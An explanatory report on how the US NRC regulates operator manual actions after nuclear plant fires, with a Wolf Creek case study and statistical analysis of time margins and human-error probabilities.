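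Public interest groups and individuals mostly opposed the new option and wanted the agency to keep the existing rules, while the plants thought the option demanded too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service supported the staff's later recommendation to withdraw the proposal.

The NRC had proposed the rule mainly to avoid exemption requests. Companies said they would still have to file numerous requests, because many of their fire areas lacked automatic suppression or their actions would not meet the criteria. This prediction led the NRC to conclude that the rule would not achieve its purpose, and it announced the withdrawal in March 2006.

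The NRC therefore did not find that manual actions are unsafe, or concede that sprinklers were unnecessary, when it withdrew the proposal. If the companies were right that many of their manual actions would have fallen short of the proposed criteria, or were in rooms without automatic suppression, then the existing arrangements offered less protection than the NRC considered adequate for a general rule. They might still have been acceptable in particular rooms, such as those with little to burn.

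### The routes that remained

With the fourth option gone, a plant that relied on an unapproved action in a III.G.2 area had several ways to comply:

- It could change the plant, for example by moving cables or building a barrier, or it could provide an alternative shutdown system under III.G.3.
- It could ask for an exemption from Appendix R or, if its fire protection requirements were in its license, for a license amendment.
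- It could adopt NFPA 805 and justify the action through an analysis of performance and risk.

When reviewing an exemption request, the NRC weighs the manual action against the room's other fire protection. In past approvals, it considered how much combustible material the room held and what kind, whether the room needed automatic detection and suppression, how well the plant could fight a fire by hand, and how long operators had to act. It granted many requests and refused some, and a request could fail because of conditions in the room even if the operators were quick.

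NFPA 805 gives plants more freedom. The NRC suggested it in 2005 to plants that wanted to show they didn't need detectors or automatic suppression in a particular area. But a plant that adopts the standard has to analyze its fire risks and change the basis of its license, and the NRC staff warned in 2003 that this might be too expensive for some plants. For a plant with only a few troublesome manual actions, an exemption or a new barrier could well be cheaper.

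The NRC also decided to end leniency under the 1998 guidance in September 2006, six months after the withdrawal notice. Plants that had started corrective action by then had until March 2009 to finish, or longer if they were moving to NFPA 805. In the meantime, they could keep using their manual actions as a temporary safeguard if the actions met the criteria in the inspection procedure. A plant could rely for up to three years on an action that had put it in violation, but this was probably safer than removing the action before anything had replaced it.

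The agency followed the notice with a regulatory issue summary, RIS 2006-10, dated June 30, 2006. It had said it would use this summary to restate what III.G.2 requires, explain how to comply and tell plants when the leniency would end. Such summaries explain the NRC's position and do not create new requirements. The NRC's online list *Related Documents About Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* includes further enforcement guidance from a year later, on manual actions that plants used as temporary safeguards against fire-damaged circuits. NUREG-1852 came out in October 2007, and in November 2009 the NRC issued a second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.189, its general guidance on fire protection.

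The last entries on the list, from 2010, are progress reports on "closing" fire protection issues. The NRC updated the page as late as March 2023 but lists nothing newer, so the policy debate seems to have largely subsided after 2010. Inspections continue, and the agency still rates how serious each fire protection deficiency is, using methods whose technical basis it published in 2026.

### Wolf Creek's dispute with the NRC

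The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas went through most of this process. In documents supporting the plant's license, Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation had told the NRC that a plant area would have either the separation that III.G.2 requires or a "diverse means" of shutting down that a fire would not affect. The company took "diverse means" to include any reasonable method. It considered operating valves and breakers by hand reasonable, because operators do that every day, but not repairs.

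NRC inspectors disagreed in 2005 and issued a violation, rated green, the lowest level of safety significance. The company contested it in April 2006, a month after the NRC withdrew the proposed rule. That July the agency rejected the claim that the license allowed manual actions in place of separation. It applied the leniency it had announced in March, which gave the company until March 5, 2009, to correct the violation.

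The company first checked whether fire damage to the circuits could cause the faults that its manual actions were meant to correct. This check eliminated none of the actions, but the thermal-hydraulic analysis that followed eliminated some. The company then modified the plant where it thought the cost was worthwhile, rerouting cables, moving instruments, wrapping some conduits and creating a new fire area.

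For the remaining actions, the plant either considered modifications too expensive or thought the NRC was likely to accept the action because there was time to spare. It evaluated these actions against NUREG-1852. The margins in that evaluation are therefore probably better than those for the plant's original set of actions, and they are weak evidence about other plants.

### Six actions in eight fire areas

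The evaluation, document E-1F9900, covers six manual actions for fires in eight areas. Three control the steam generator relief valves after a fire in the auxiliary building corridor. Two stop the containment spray pumps, one for each train. The last closes an air supply valve, which shuts several other valves.

In seven of the eight areas, the concern is containment spray, which sprays water inside the containment building to lower the pressure after an accident. If a fire causes a spray pump to start and its discharge valve to open, the pump drains a storage tank that the plant needs for cold shutdown. The company calculated that the pump could run for 60 minutes before the tank fell too low. The operator stops the pump by opening its breaker, which takes six minutes, including the time to put on protective clothing against electrical flashes.

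The table gives the company's times in minutes. The factor in the last column is the time available after the first alarm divided by the time needed to confirm the fire, diagnose the problem and act. The time needed excludes the allowance for uncertainty, and the factor is not the company's own.

| Location of fire | First alarm | Confirmation and diagnosis | Action | Allowance for uncertainty | Time available from ignition | Time left | Factor |
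|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building corridor (A-16) | 4 | 7 | 27 | 26 | 200 | 136 | 5.8 |
| Cable chases C-18 and C-24 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 60 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Lower cable spreading room (C-21) | 1 | 7 | 21 | 13 | 50 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Upper cable spreading room (C-22) | 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 60 | 39 | 4.5 |
| Cable chases C-23 and C-33 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 60 | 34 | 3.3 |
| Cable chase C-30 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 60 | 26 | 2.8 |

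A cable chase is a small, locked room full of cables, in this case about 12 feet square. Each chase has only one smoke detector, so the company allowed five minutes for someone to go and confirm the fire. In the larger rooms, several detectors would sound, so the crew would not need to check.

In seven of the eight areas, an operator could take twice as long and still arrive with time to spare, so the allowance for uncertainty hardly matters.

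One operator on each shift is responsible for all these actions and has no fire brigade, security or control room duties. The operator carries a radio, a flashlight, wire cutters and a master key for doors whose electronic locks have failed. The company also checked that the crew would still have working instruments despite the fire. For containment spray, these include two gauges for storage tank level and two for containment pressure.

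The company would have counted an action as reliable if any time remained after the allowance, even one minute. The result depends on whether the allowance is large enough, and parts of it look small. The company allowed three minutes for differences in strength, size and thinking between operators, whether the work took six minutes or 27. In the NRC's harder cooling water case, with a base time of 32 minutes, the expert panel's suggestions for such differences added up to between 5 and 13 minutes.

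### How the company timed the actions

The company timed several operators as they simulated each action, more than the single crew that NUREG-1852 initially calls for. The operators started from a room beside the control room because the company assumed they would already have reported there for instructions.

It did not time the diagnosis in the same exercise. It judged that a control room crew would identify the need for an action within seven minutes of confirming the fire, based on the procedure's layout and how crews had performed in fire drills. The crew reviews possible manual actions right after calling out the fire brigade and requesting outside help, and keeps watching for signs that it needs one.

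This is a reasonable way to estimate the time, but it doesn't show that a crew would reach the right diagnosis. All six actions are reactive, so the operator doesn't set out until the control room has recognized the fault. The NRC wanted a demonstration to run from the first alarm to the final check partly to test the diagnosis. When drills and walkthroughs are run separately, the connection between them is left to judgment.

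Smoke could be a problem in one area, cable chase C-30. Firefighters would have to open its door, which leads into the space behind the control room, where the operator goes for instructions. The company argued that firefighters would take care to limit the smoke and that a room of that size would not need the door open for long. Detection is also slowest in C-30, at nine minutes, because the ceiling is more than 25 feet high.

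### The weakest case

A fire in the lower cable spreading room could cause several faults at once. It could start containment spray and open the pressurizer spray valves, which lower the reactor's pressure. It could also keep the letdown valves open, draining coolant from the reactor's cooling system, and open two of the steam generator relief valves. Operators don't need to act on the relief valves, but opening them shortens the time the plant can tolerate the loss of coolant. The company put that limit at 50 minutes after ignition.

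Closing the air supply valve shuts both the letdown and the pressurizer spray valves. The air supply valve is about 10 feet above the floor, so the operator needs a ladder to reach it. Operators did this job in nine minutes, and the letdown and spray valves take up to three more minutes to close. The company assumed that the operator would first stop the spray pump, which takes six minutes, and spend three minutes going back to the control room. The whole sequence takes 21 minutes, or 28 with the diagnosis.

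The first alarm comes one minute after ignition, which leaves 49 minutes for 28 minutes of work, a factor of 1.75. A factor of two would require 56 minutes, seven more than the plant has. Adding the company's own 13-minute allowance to the 28 minutes instead leaves eight minutes to spare. The NRC accepts both methods, so whether this action passes depends on which one is used.

The true margin is probably larger, because the company's assumption that every fault occurs at ignition is pessimistic. The radios should also survive a fire in this room, so the operator could skip the trip back to the control room. Skipping that trip would by itself raise the factor to 1.96.

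The order of the work matters more. The company put the more urgent job second because the crew will respond to whichever fault it identifies first. If the operator closed the air valve first, the letdown valves would be shut 20 minutes after ignition. With five minutes allowed for the walk back from the auxiliary building, the operator could stop the spray pump at minute 28, before its limit of 60. Both jobs would meet a factor-of-two time margin. An instruction to deal with the air valve first would help whenever the crew knew about both faults, and so would a second operator.

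The diagnosis time, by contrast, may be too short. The company allowed seven minutes for this room, the same as for a fire that only starts a spray pump. A crew facing open relief valves, falling pressure, draining coolant and an unwanted spray might well take longer to work out what was happening. If the diagnosis took 16 minutes instead of seven, the eight minutes to spare would be gone.

The company also argued that a fire in this room is unlikely to cause these faults. The cables are of a type that does not readily catch fire by itself, and the only notable ignition sources are two electric heaters. One is six inches from a stack of trays that includes the letdown and pressurizer spray cables. The company expected those cables to escape damage because they are lower than the heater, the trays above them have steel covers, and there are sprinklers nearby. This argument relies on defense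 in depth and does not reduce the time the operator needs to act.

The company made a similar argument about the auxiliary building corridor, where Thermo-Lag still covers most of the conduit for two of the three relief valves. The company doesn't count the Thermo-Lag as a rated barrier, but argued that it gives substantial protection and makes a fire unlikely to affect all three valves. This is a sensible use of a barrier with a known weakness, as long as safe shutdown doesn't depend on the barrier.

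### Approval and later changes

In December 2010 the NRC approved the evaluation through an amendment to the plant's license. By then the agency had also narrowed the range of actions that need its permission. According to Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, NRC staff wrote a 2008 paper on fire-damaged circuits that separated the equipment a plant counts on to reach hot shutdown from other equipment that could interfere if it malfunctioned. A plant still needs approval before it relies on a manual action for the first kind, but not for the second if it can show that the action is feasible and reliable.

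The company placed the faults behind all six of its actions in the second category. Containment spray, for example, isn't needed to shut the plant down after a fire, though an unwanted spray can drain water that the plant needs later. The distinction is sensible in principle, since losing the only protected pump is usually worse than having an unneeded one running. But the categories don't reflect how urgent an action is, since draining coolant is in the less strict category and has the shortest deadline in the evaluation.

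The classification also affects which changes need NRC approval. The company needs approval to add an action for equipment in the first category, or to cut the time margin of such an action by more than 10 percent. For the second category, which includes everything in the current evaluation, it can revise an action without approval if its analysis still shows that the action is feasible and reliable. Under the company's test, the eight-minute margin in the lower cable spreading room could shrink to one minute without a new NRC review, although inspectors could question the analysis afterwards.

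## What a time margin says about the probability of failure

The expert panel meant its factor of two to give "high confidence of a low probability of failure". The NRC illustrates this with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure is no more than 0.01, or one failure in a hundred such fires. The panel did not calculate whether its factor would meet this goal. A rough calculation suggests that it would only if crews' times vary very little.

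### The chance of being late

Operators are late if an action takes longer than the plant can wait:

P(late) = P(time required > time available)

To work this out, an analyst must know how much the time required varies from crew to crew and from one occasion to the next. Analysts often assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Most times are then near the median, but a few are much longer. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, measures the spread. If the median is 9 minutes and σ is 0.3, about two-thirds of the times fall between 6.7 and 12.1 minutes, and one in a hundred exceeds 18.

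Suppose the time available is fixed at exactly twice the demonstrated time, and the demonstration is as hard as a real fire. If the demonstrated time happens to be the median, the chance of being late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln 2 / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the plant has instead timed one randomly chosen crew, the demonstrated time and the time in the fire are two independent draws from the same distribution, and σ√2 replaces σ in the formula.

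The table gives the results of both calculations. They are this report's own illustration, not NRC figures.

| σ | Slowest 5 percent take at least | P(late), demonstrated time is the median | P(late), demonstrated time is one random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times the median | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times the median | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 times the median | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times the median | 0.08 | 0.16 |

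With σ at 0.3, a time margin of a factor of two gives the panel's 0.01 probability of failure if the plant knows the median crew time. If the plant has timed only one randomly chosen crew, the probability is about five times as high, because the crew in the demonstration may have been unusually quick.

The 95 percent confidence is harder to reach. The margin has to reach the 99th percentile of times, which lies 2.33 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. It also has to allow for the possibility that the demonstrating crew was among the fastest 5 percent, which adds another 1.64 standard deviations. The factor a plant needs is therefore e^(3.97σ), or 3.3 for a σ of 0.3. A factor of two is enough only if σ is no more than about 0.17. Timing five crews and averaging the logarithms of their times would reduce the 3.3 to 2.5 if the plant already knew σ. If it had to estimate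 σ from the same five times, it would need a factor larger than 2.5.

All these figures leave out the effects of the fire itself. Suppose σ is 0.3 and the demonstrated time is the median, but smoke and noise make a typical response 25 percent slower than in the demonstration. The chance of being late then rises from 0.01 to 0.06. If the typical response is 50 percent slower, it rises to 0.17.

### What a run of successes proves

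A plant could avoid assumptions about the distribution by simply counting successes. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent and equally difficult. The highest p that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes a perfect run only 5 percent likely:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure |
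|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.01 |

By this measure, one successful demonstration is almost no evidence that an action is reliable, since even an action that fails 19 times out of 20 will sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Trained operators surely fail less often than that at pulling a fuse, but the evidence for this is their training and experience with similar tasks, not the single success.

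Collecting enough trials would take decades. A plant with five crews, each demonstrating an action once every two years, would need about 24 years for 59 trials and 120 years for 299. The trials also wouldn't be fully independent, because the same people would take part repeatedly.

Recording how long crews take gives more information than recording only whether they succeed. Finishing in 9 minutes when 20 are available is stronger evidence of reliability than finishing in 19, although both count as one success. But to estimate a failure probability of 0.01 from a few recorded times, an analyst has to assume a distribution, and the estimate depends on slow responses that have probably never been observed at the plant.

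### How much crews' times vary

The NRC's current method for estimating the probability of human failure uses the same lateness formula. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe the method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* and recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had tried four kinds of distribution on measured response times, and the lognormal fitted best.

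An analyst who has only a single estimate of the time required can treat it as the median and use a σ of 0.28. If the time available is twice that estimate, the probability of being late is about 0.007, slightly lower than the panel's 0.01. The 0.28 comes from actions inside control rooms. The NRC allows analysts to use it for actions elsewhere in the plant, but warns that the results may be too optimistic because times there could vary more.

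The control room data don't support a single value. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research organization, and data from a research simulator at Halden in Norway. The slowest 5 percent of crews took up to six times the median time. For long actions, Chang considers twice the median a reasonable bound.

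If the ratio is two, by definition 5 percent of crews are late when the time available is twice the median. If the ratio is six, σ is about 1.09, and 26 percent of crews are late with that same time available. For only 1 percent to be late, the time available would have to be more than 12 times the median. These figures probably overstate how often crews are late through slowness alone, because the data include crews that made mistakes, such as starting with the wrong procedure and switching later. IDHEAS-ECA counts such mistakes separately.

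A preliminary NRC analysis found that times vary most, proportionally, for actions shorter than about 20 minutes. This agrees with the 2004 panel's estimates, in which the extra minutes hardly depended on the length of the action. In both, a factor-of-two margin is less likely to be enough for a 5-minute action than for a 50-minute one. This may be because a long action has many steps, and a delay in one is partly offset by a quick result in another. But some crews are slow throughout, and they also start their next action later.

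Chang also reports that there is little timing data for work outside control rooms, which includes every operator manual action. The NRC has been trying to improve its guidance on both distributions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes one such effort, a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in which four NRC specialists and two from industry discussed how to estimate the times. The organizers did not ask them for numbers. In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) propose starting with a basic distribution and adjusting it for conditions that affect performance.

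### Uncertainty in the time available

The time available is uncertain too. Suh (2021) notes that risk analyses of reactor core damage normally use a single best estimate of it. Chang accepts fixed values until better guidance exists, partly because operators' actions can change the time available. But the NRC warns in IDHEAS-ECA that using a single value underestimates the chance that operators will act too late.

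In one of the NRC's examples, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, while the time available has a median of 30 and a 95th percentile of 35. If both are lognormal, the chance of being late is about 0.003. If the analyst treats the median time available as a firm limit, the calculated chance falls to about 0.0001. A deliberately short estimate of the time available, which Appendix A of NUREG-1852 calls for, largely avoids this error.

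The same example has a margin of only 50 percent between the medians, but the chance of being late is lower than with a factor of two and a σ of 0.3. The chance is lower because the assumed times vary so little, with a σ of only about 0.11 for the time required. A smaller margin can therefore be safer than a larger one if the times are known more precisely.

### Doing the wrong thing in time

An operator can also have plenty of time and open the wrong breaker. IDHEAS-ECA therefore estimates two probabilities. Pt is the chance that a crew working correctly at a normal pace runs out of time. Pc is the chance that the crew makes an error that defeats the action even though it has enough time. The method combines them as

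P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If Pt is 0.01 and Pc is 0.02, the total is about 0.03. If σ is 0.3 and the plant doubles the time available again, to four times the median, Pt falls to a few in a million, but the total falls only to about 0.02 because Pc is unchanged. Past a certain point, extra time has almost no effect on this part of the calculation.

To estimate Pc, the analyst looks for errors of five kinds. The crew may fail to notice a signal, misunderstand it, choose the wrong response, carry out the response incorrectly or coordinate badly with another team. For each kind of error that applies, the analyst finds a base probability from three conditions: how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Other conditions, such as poor procedures or bad visibility, have weights that raise the base:

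error probability = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor

For example, if the base is 0.005 and two conditions have weights of 2 and 3, the multiplier is 4 and the error probability is 0.02. The recovery factor is normally 1. An analyst can raise it, which lowers the error probability, if the crew has a good chance of correcting the error.

Extra time can matter here only if the situation meets four NRC conditions: the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, something in the plant reveals the mistake, someone is responsible for watching for it, and the signal comes early enough. An operator who pulls the wrong fuse may meet all four if the control room sees that the valve still has power. A crew that trusts a false pressure reading does not meet the second condition, however much time it has. The NRC also cautions that the base probabilities already assume some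 checking by colleagues, so an analyst who adds a recovery factor may count the same checking twice.

Time pressure raises Pc because people who feel rushed make more mistakes. A generous margin can therefore reduce both probabilities. But the lateness formula doesn't include the reduction in Pc, and a factor of two doesn't show how large that reduction is.

A crew can make errors that timing its actions may not reveal, such as deciding too late to leave the control room. NUREG-1852 doesn't cover this decision, but some manual actions depend on it. Lindeman, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Summary of Joint EPRI/NRC-RES Main Control Room Abandonment Research Project*, distinguish two situations. If smoke makes the room uninhabitable, analysts assume that the crew will leave. If the fire has damaged the controls, most plants' procedures don't say exactly when to give up on them, so the crew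 has to judge when to leave. It might stay too long even though the operators could have finished every later action on time. By 2016, no American crew had abandoned its control room because of a fire, and realistic simulator training for doing so was very uncommon.

Lindeman and colleagues also point out that analysts have to examine the whole coordinated response, with a timeline for each operator. If five actions are all necessary and each has an independent failure probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.05.

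### Putting a number on actions after a fire

NUREG-1921, a joint guide to human reliability in fires by the NRC (2012) and the Electric Power Research Institute, includes a quick "scoping" method that uses the 2004 panel's result directly. If the time margin is at least 100 percent, a factor of two, the method assigns the action the lowest failure probability available for its circumstances. If the margin is below 50 percent, the method assumes that the action fails.

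The lowest probability of failure is 0.001, for a simple action in the control room after the fire is out, with more than 30 minutes available, a time margin of at least 100 percent and procedures that fit the situation. Worse conditions increase this probability by a multiplier.

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| The fire is still burning | 10 |
| 30 minutes or less are available | 5 |
| The action is complicated to carry out | 5 |
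| The time margin is at least 50 but less than 100 percent | 5 |
| Operators do the work outside the control room | 2 |
| Each step up in smoke, the second of which requires breathing apparatus | 2 |

In one of the NRC's examples, an operator does a simple job outside the control room during a fire, with no smoke on the way, more than 30 minutes available and a margin of 75 percent. The method gives a failure probability of 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5, or 0.1. It gives 0.02 if the margin is 100 percent and 1 if the margin is 49 percent. The NRC recognizes that the jump to 1 is artificial and advises a detailed analysis if the margin is close to 50 percent and the result matters.

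In the relief valve example in NUREG-1852, the operator needs 9 minutes and has 20. The margin is 122 percent, so the action passes the factor-of-two test. But the fire is still burning, less than 30 minutes are available and the work is outside the control room. With the same multipliers, the failure probability is 0.1 even without smoke, which is ten times the figure that the NRC used to illustrate the panel's aim.

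This doesn't show that operators would fail one time in ten. The scoping method is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that most types of fire burn for 70 minutes, although the NRC's figures suggest that only about a quarter of fires last longer than 20 minutes and 1 percent longer than 70. The NRC also says that the probabilities have no direct empirical basis. Specialists chose them from experience and compared the lowest one with values from older methods. Because the scoping method takes its 100 percent margin from the 2004 panel, it isn't independent evidence that the panel was right.

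The method also checks things other than time. If the signals the crew receives don't match the procedure, the failure probability is 1, whatever the time margin. If the fire has made important instruments misleading and the crew has to recover from an error those instruments caused, the probability is five times higher than it would otherwise be.

NUREG-1921 describes more detailed methods for more important actions. One lists eight ways a crew might reach the wrong decision, such as overlooking a signal, misreading it or skipping a step in the procedure. Another focuses on time and is based on the same experiments that Chang discusses. According to Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the inputs to this second method include the delay before the crew gets its cue, the time needed to carry out the action and the crews' median response time.

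South Korean plants have used NUREG-1852 to select manual actions that counter several spurious operations at once. *A Study on Quantification of Operator Manual Action for Fire PSA* (2023), from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, examines how to include those actions in a fire risk analysis. It identifies a need to account for breathing apparatus worn outside the control room and to build detailed timelines that connect manual actions with leaving the control room. A plant can pass the test in NUREG-1852 without estimating how much the apparatus raises the chance of failure.

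### A pass mark or a probability

The Wolf Creek evaluation shows that a factor-of-two test is only a rough guide to the chance of being late. Its weakest case had a factor of 1.75. If the company's times are medians and σ is 0.3, the chance of being late is about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for a factor of two. The difference is modest, but the first case fails the test and the second passes. The corridor fire, with a factor of 5.8, also passes, although by the same formula its chance of being late is practically zero. Any real risk in that case comes from a wrong diagnosis or a failure that nobody has thought of.

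The NRC acknowledges in NUREG-1852 that if time is short and the action is complicated, the "all-or-none" nature of deterministic analysis may make it impossible to evaluate the action under the NUREG's criteria.

A plant can also combine a probability of failure with the frequency of fires. The BWR Owners' Group estimated that a fire requiring manual actions would occur in a typical area about once in 10,000 years. If operators then failed one time in ten, a fire followed by operator failure would occur about once in 100,000 years. If they failed one time in a hundred, it would occur about once in a million years. The group's estimate was rough, but a plant could use figures like these to decide which of its fire areas most needs a barrier, whereas the factor-of-two test treats all areas alike.

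The probabilities depend too heavily on σ. Between the first and last rows of the lateness table, σ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of being late rises about 300-fold. Without data from outside the control room, an analyst could defend either value, and a plant that wanted approval would have a reason to choose the lower one. A reviewer can check a demonstrated time much more easily, by timing a crew.

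The criteria in NUREG-1852 for instruments, procedures and staffing also reduce the chance of a wrong action, though nobody calculates by how much. A plant that replaced them with an estimated Pc would lose specific safeguards and rely on a number supported by little data.

For a simple preventive action with hours to spare, the deterministic test is probably enough. For a short or reactive action, a reviewer would learn more by also asking for the chance of finishing late at several values of σ and a separate estimate of the chance that the crew does the wrong thing.

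Plants could slowly narrow the range by recording every time from training and demonstrations, including the failures. If 20 independent timings gave a σ of 0.3, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.44. With a factor of two and a known median, the chance of being late would then be between 0.001 and 0.06. That is precise enough to identify a plant's worst actions, but not to show that any action meets the 0.01 in the NRC's illustration.

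## Other nuclear rules that credit an operator's response time

Operators may also have to act quickly after a pipe break, the loss of an automatic system or a software fault. The rules for these cases developed separately from the fire rules and set out different ways to assess an operator's response time.

### Prescribed minimum times

In 1978, the NRC identified a need for a time criterion for operators' safety actions, including a way to decide which actions had to be automatic. *Item B-17* on the NRC's list of generic safety issues gives an example from pressurized-water reactors. After a pipe break, the emergency cooling system first injects water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs out, the system must switch to recirculating water that has collected in the containment building. At some plants, operators made this switch by hand, and the time they had depended on the size of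 the break.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set minimum response times for these actions. An action could be credited if the plant's safety analysis gave operators at least the minimum time. Otherwise, the designers had to automate the action or change the system.

The minimum intervals are requirements for the design and do not predict how fast people work. According to a summary of an earlier edition in the standards catalog GlobalSpec, plants should not use them to set actual action times in procedures or training.

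As a made-up example, suppose the standard prescribes 15 minutes for an action. A plant whose tank lasts 25 minutes after the alarm can credit its operators even if nobody has timed its crew, which might need 30 minutes because the controls are badly laid out. If the tank lasts only 12 minutes, the plant can't credit its operators, even if they do the job in 6 minutes in a simulator.

This approach makes more sense early in a project. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes the 1984 criteria as simple timing requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins and delays. At that stage there is usually no finished control room or crew to time, so a cautious general figure is better than a guess.

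The NRC reviewed the 1994 edition of the standard, which covered actions that plants need after the accidents they were designed to withstand. It found the data too broad and the times too conservative for most fire actions. Much of the reason is probably that a plant seeking credit for a fire action already exists, so its operators can walk the route with a stopwatch. An interval meant for many plants has to be long enough for the slower cases. If the NRC had used such intervals for fires, it might have rejected short jobs, such as pulling a fuse, that operators can clearly do in time.

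The 1984 edition also let operators do a safety task only if a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements. Under NUREG-1852, by contrast, plants deal with mistakes mainly by allowing extra time to correct them.

The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. The title no longer includes the word "design", and the scope now includes methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time requirements for manual actions. This brings the standard closer to NUREG-1852, because a plant needs some evidence about its own operators to validate a time.

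### When people replace automatic systems

In the 1990s, more plants began crediting operator actions in place of automatic ones, or giving operators less time to act than the NRC had originally approved. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that plants often made these changes without properly considering human performance.

One case involved the same switch to recirculation that had prompted the search for a time criterion. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the NRC had approved a partly automatic switchover with more than ten manual actions. In March 1996 the plant changed its emergency procedures, which shortened the time operators had. After a small pipe break, they would have 11.3 minutes.

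The plant had tested its crews, but its simulator could not reproduce the worst case, in which a valve between the storage tank and the pumps fails to close automatically and operators have to take extra steps. The test times therefore did not include those steps. The plant's analysis also left out mistakes that operators could credibly make. The NRC concluded that the plant had too little evidence for the shorter time.

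Tests in 1995 at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota showed that an emergency intake line could not deliver enough cooling water after an earthquake. The plant decided that operators would shut off nonessential uses of the water. In concluding that they would have enough time, the plant assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action because the plant had relied on both the canal and the operators without approval.

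When the NRC reviewed such changes, it typically considered nine matters. Most, such as procedures and training, reappear in NUREG-1852. The time operators would need to recover from credible errors and the action's importance to risk were more explicit in these reviews than in the fire criteria.

For some functions, the NRC would not accept an operator in place of an automatic system, however much time the operator had. If an automatic system that protects a reactor's safety limits breaks down, a plant can't declare it operable just because someone can do its job by hand. For other functions, the agency expected such substitutions to succeed rarely and to last only until the plant repaired the automatic system.

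At the other extreme, one plant added manual steps to a system for taking samples after an accident. The NRC decided this change didn't need its prior approval because a mistake in those steps would have had a negligible effect on the accident.

### More risk, more review

The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) gives a procedure for choosing among these responses. Reviewers first estimate how important an action is to risk, then decide how closely to examine it. The current revision appeared in September 2007, a month before NUREG-1852.

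Reviewers first estimate how much the whole change, including any new equipment, raises the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. The NRC normally rejects a change that raises this frequency greatly. Otherwise, reviewers assess the operator's action separately, because better equipment elsewhere in the same change could hide the risk that the action adds.

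They use two measures for this. The first, risk achievement worth, shows what would happen if the operators always failed:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency if the action always fails / normal core damage frequency

Suppose a plant's normal frequency is 5 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. An action needs the most thorough review, Level I, if the frequency would rise to 200, a ratio of 40, when operators always failed to perform it. The action falls into Level II if the frequency would rise to 50, a ratio of 10, and into Level III if it would rise only to 8. The levels divide at roughly 100 and 10 accidents per million reactor-years.

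The second measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the normal core damage frequency that comes from accidents in which the action fails. If a plant claims that its operators almost never fail, this share will be small, but the first measure may still be large because it is calculated as if the action had failed. An action that is already very unreliable may have a low ratio on the first measure and a large share on the second. Reviewers use whichever measure gives the stricter level.

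Reviewers can then move the action up or down a level based on factors that the risk figures may not include. For example, they consider whether operators have a new responsibility, less time or harsher working conditions, and whether a less qualified person will do the job. If the plant has no risk figures, reviewers can start from general lists of important actions, which put the manual switch to recirculation in the top group for pressurized-water reactors.

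| Level | What the NRC reviews | How the plant tests the action |
|---|---|---|
| I | Past problems, the division of work between people and machines, tasks, staffing, risk analysis, controls, procedures, training and later monitoring | More than one crew, using the simulator for control room actions and a mock-up or drill for others |
| II | Tasks, staffing, controls, procedures and training | A realistic walkthrough with at least one crew |
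| III | Whether the level is right and the change meets the regulations | Usually no test |

At Levels I and II, the NRC also checks that the change preserves defense in depth. At Level I, the licensee has to keep monitoring performance after the change so that it notices if operators lose the necessary skills.

A riskier action therefore needs more evidence, but not a larger time margin. The NRC mentions that a plant could show operators finishing some time before the deadline, but does not require it. More crews and closer analysis can reveal wrong actions as well as slow ones.

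For temporary changes, reviewers multiply the increase in core damage frequency by the time the change will last. An increase of 10 accidents per million reactor-years adds a probability of about 0.4 in a million over two weeks and 2.5 in a million over three months. The two-week figure falls in the lowest risk region, which ends at 0.5 in a million, and the three-month figure falls in the middle region. The NRC acknowledges that strict use of this calculation could allow a large increase in risk for a short time.

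### Backing up failed software

If the redundant channels of a digital protection system run identical software, one hidden defect can disable them all, much as one fire can disable redundant equipment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out how reviewers should judge a plant's defenses against it.

A plant can rule out a defect by testing, but the tests have to cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the software. Only a fairly simple device could meet this standard. The plant can also use different technology in different channels, or show that the consequences of a failure would be acceptable or that the added risk would be very small. Or it can provide another way to do the job, through either an automatic system or operator action.

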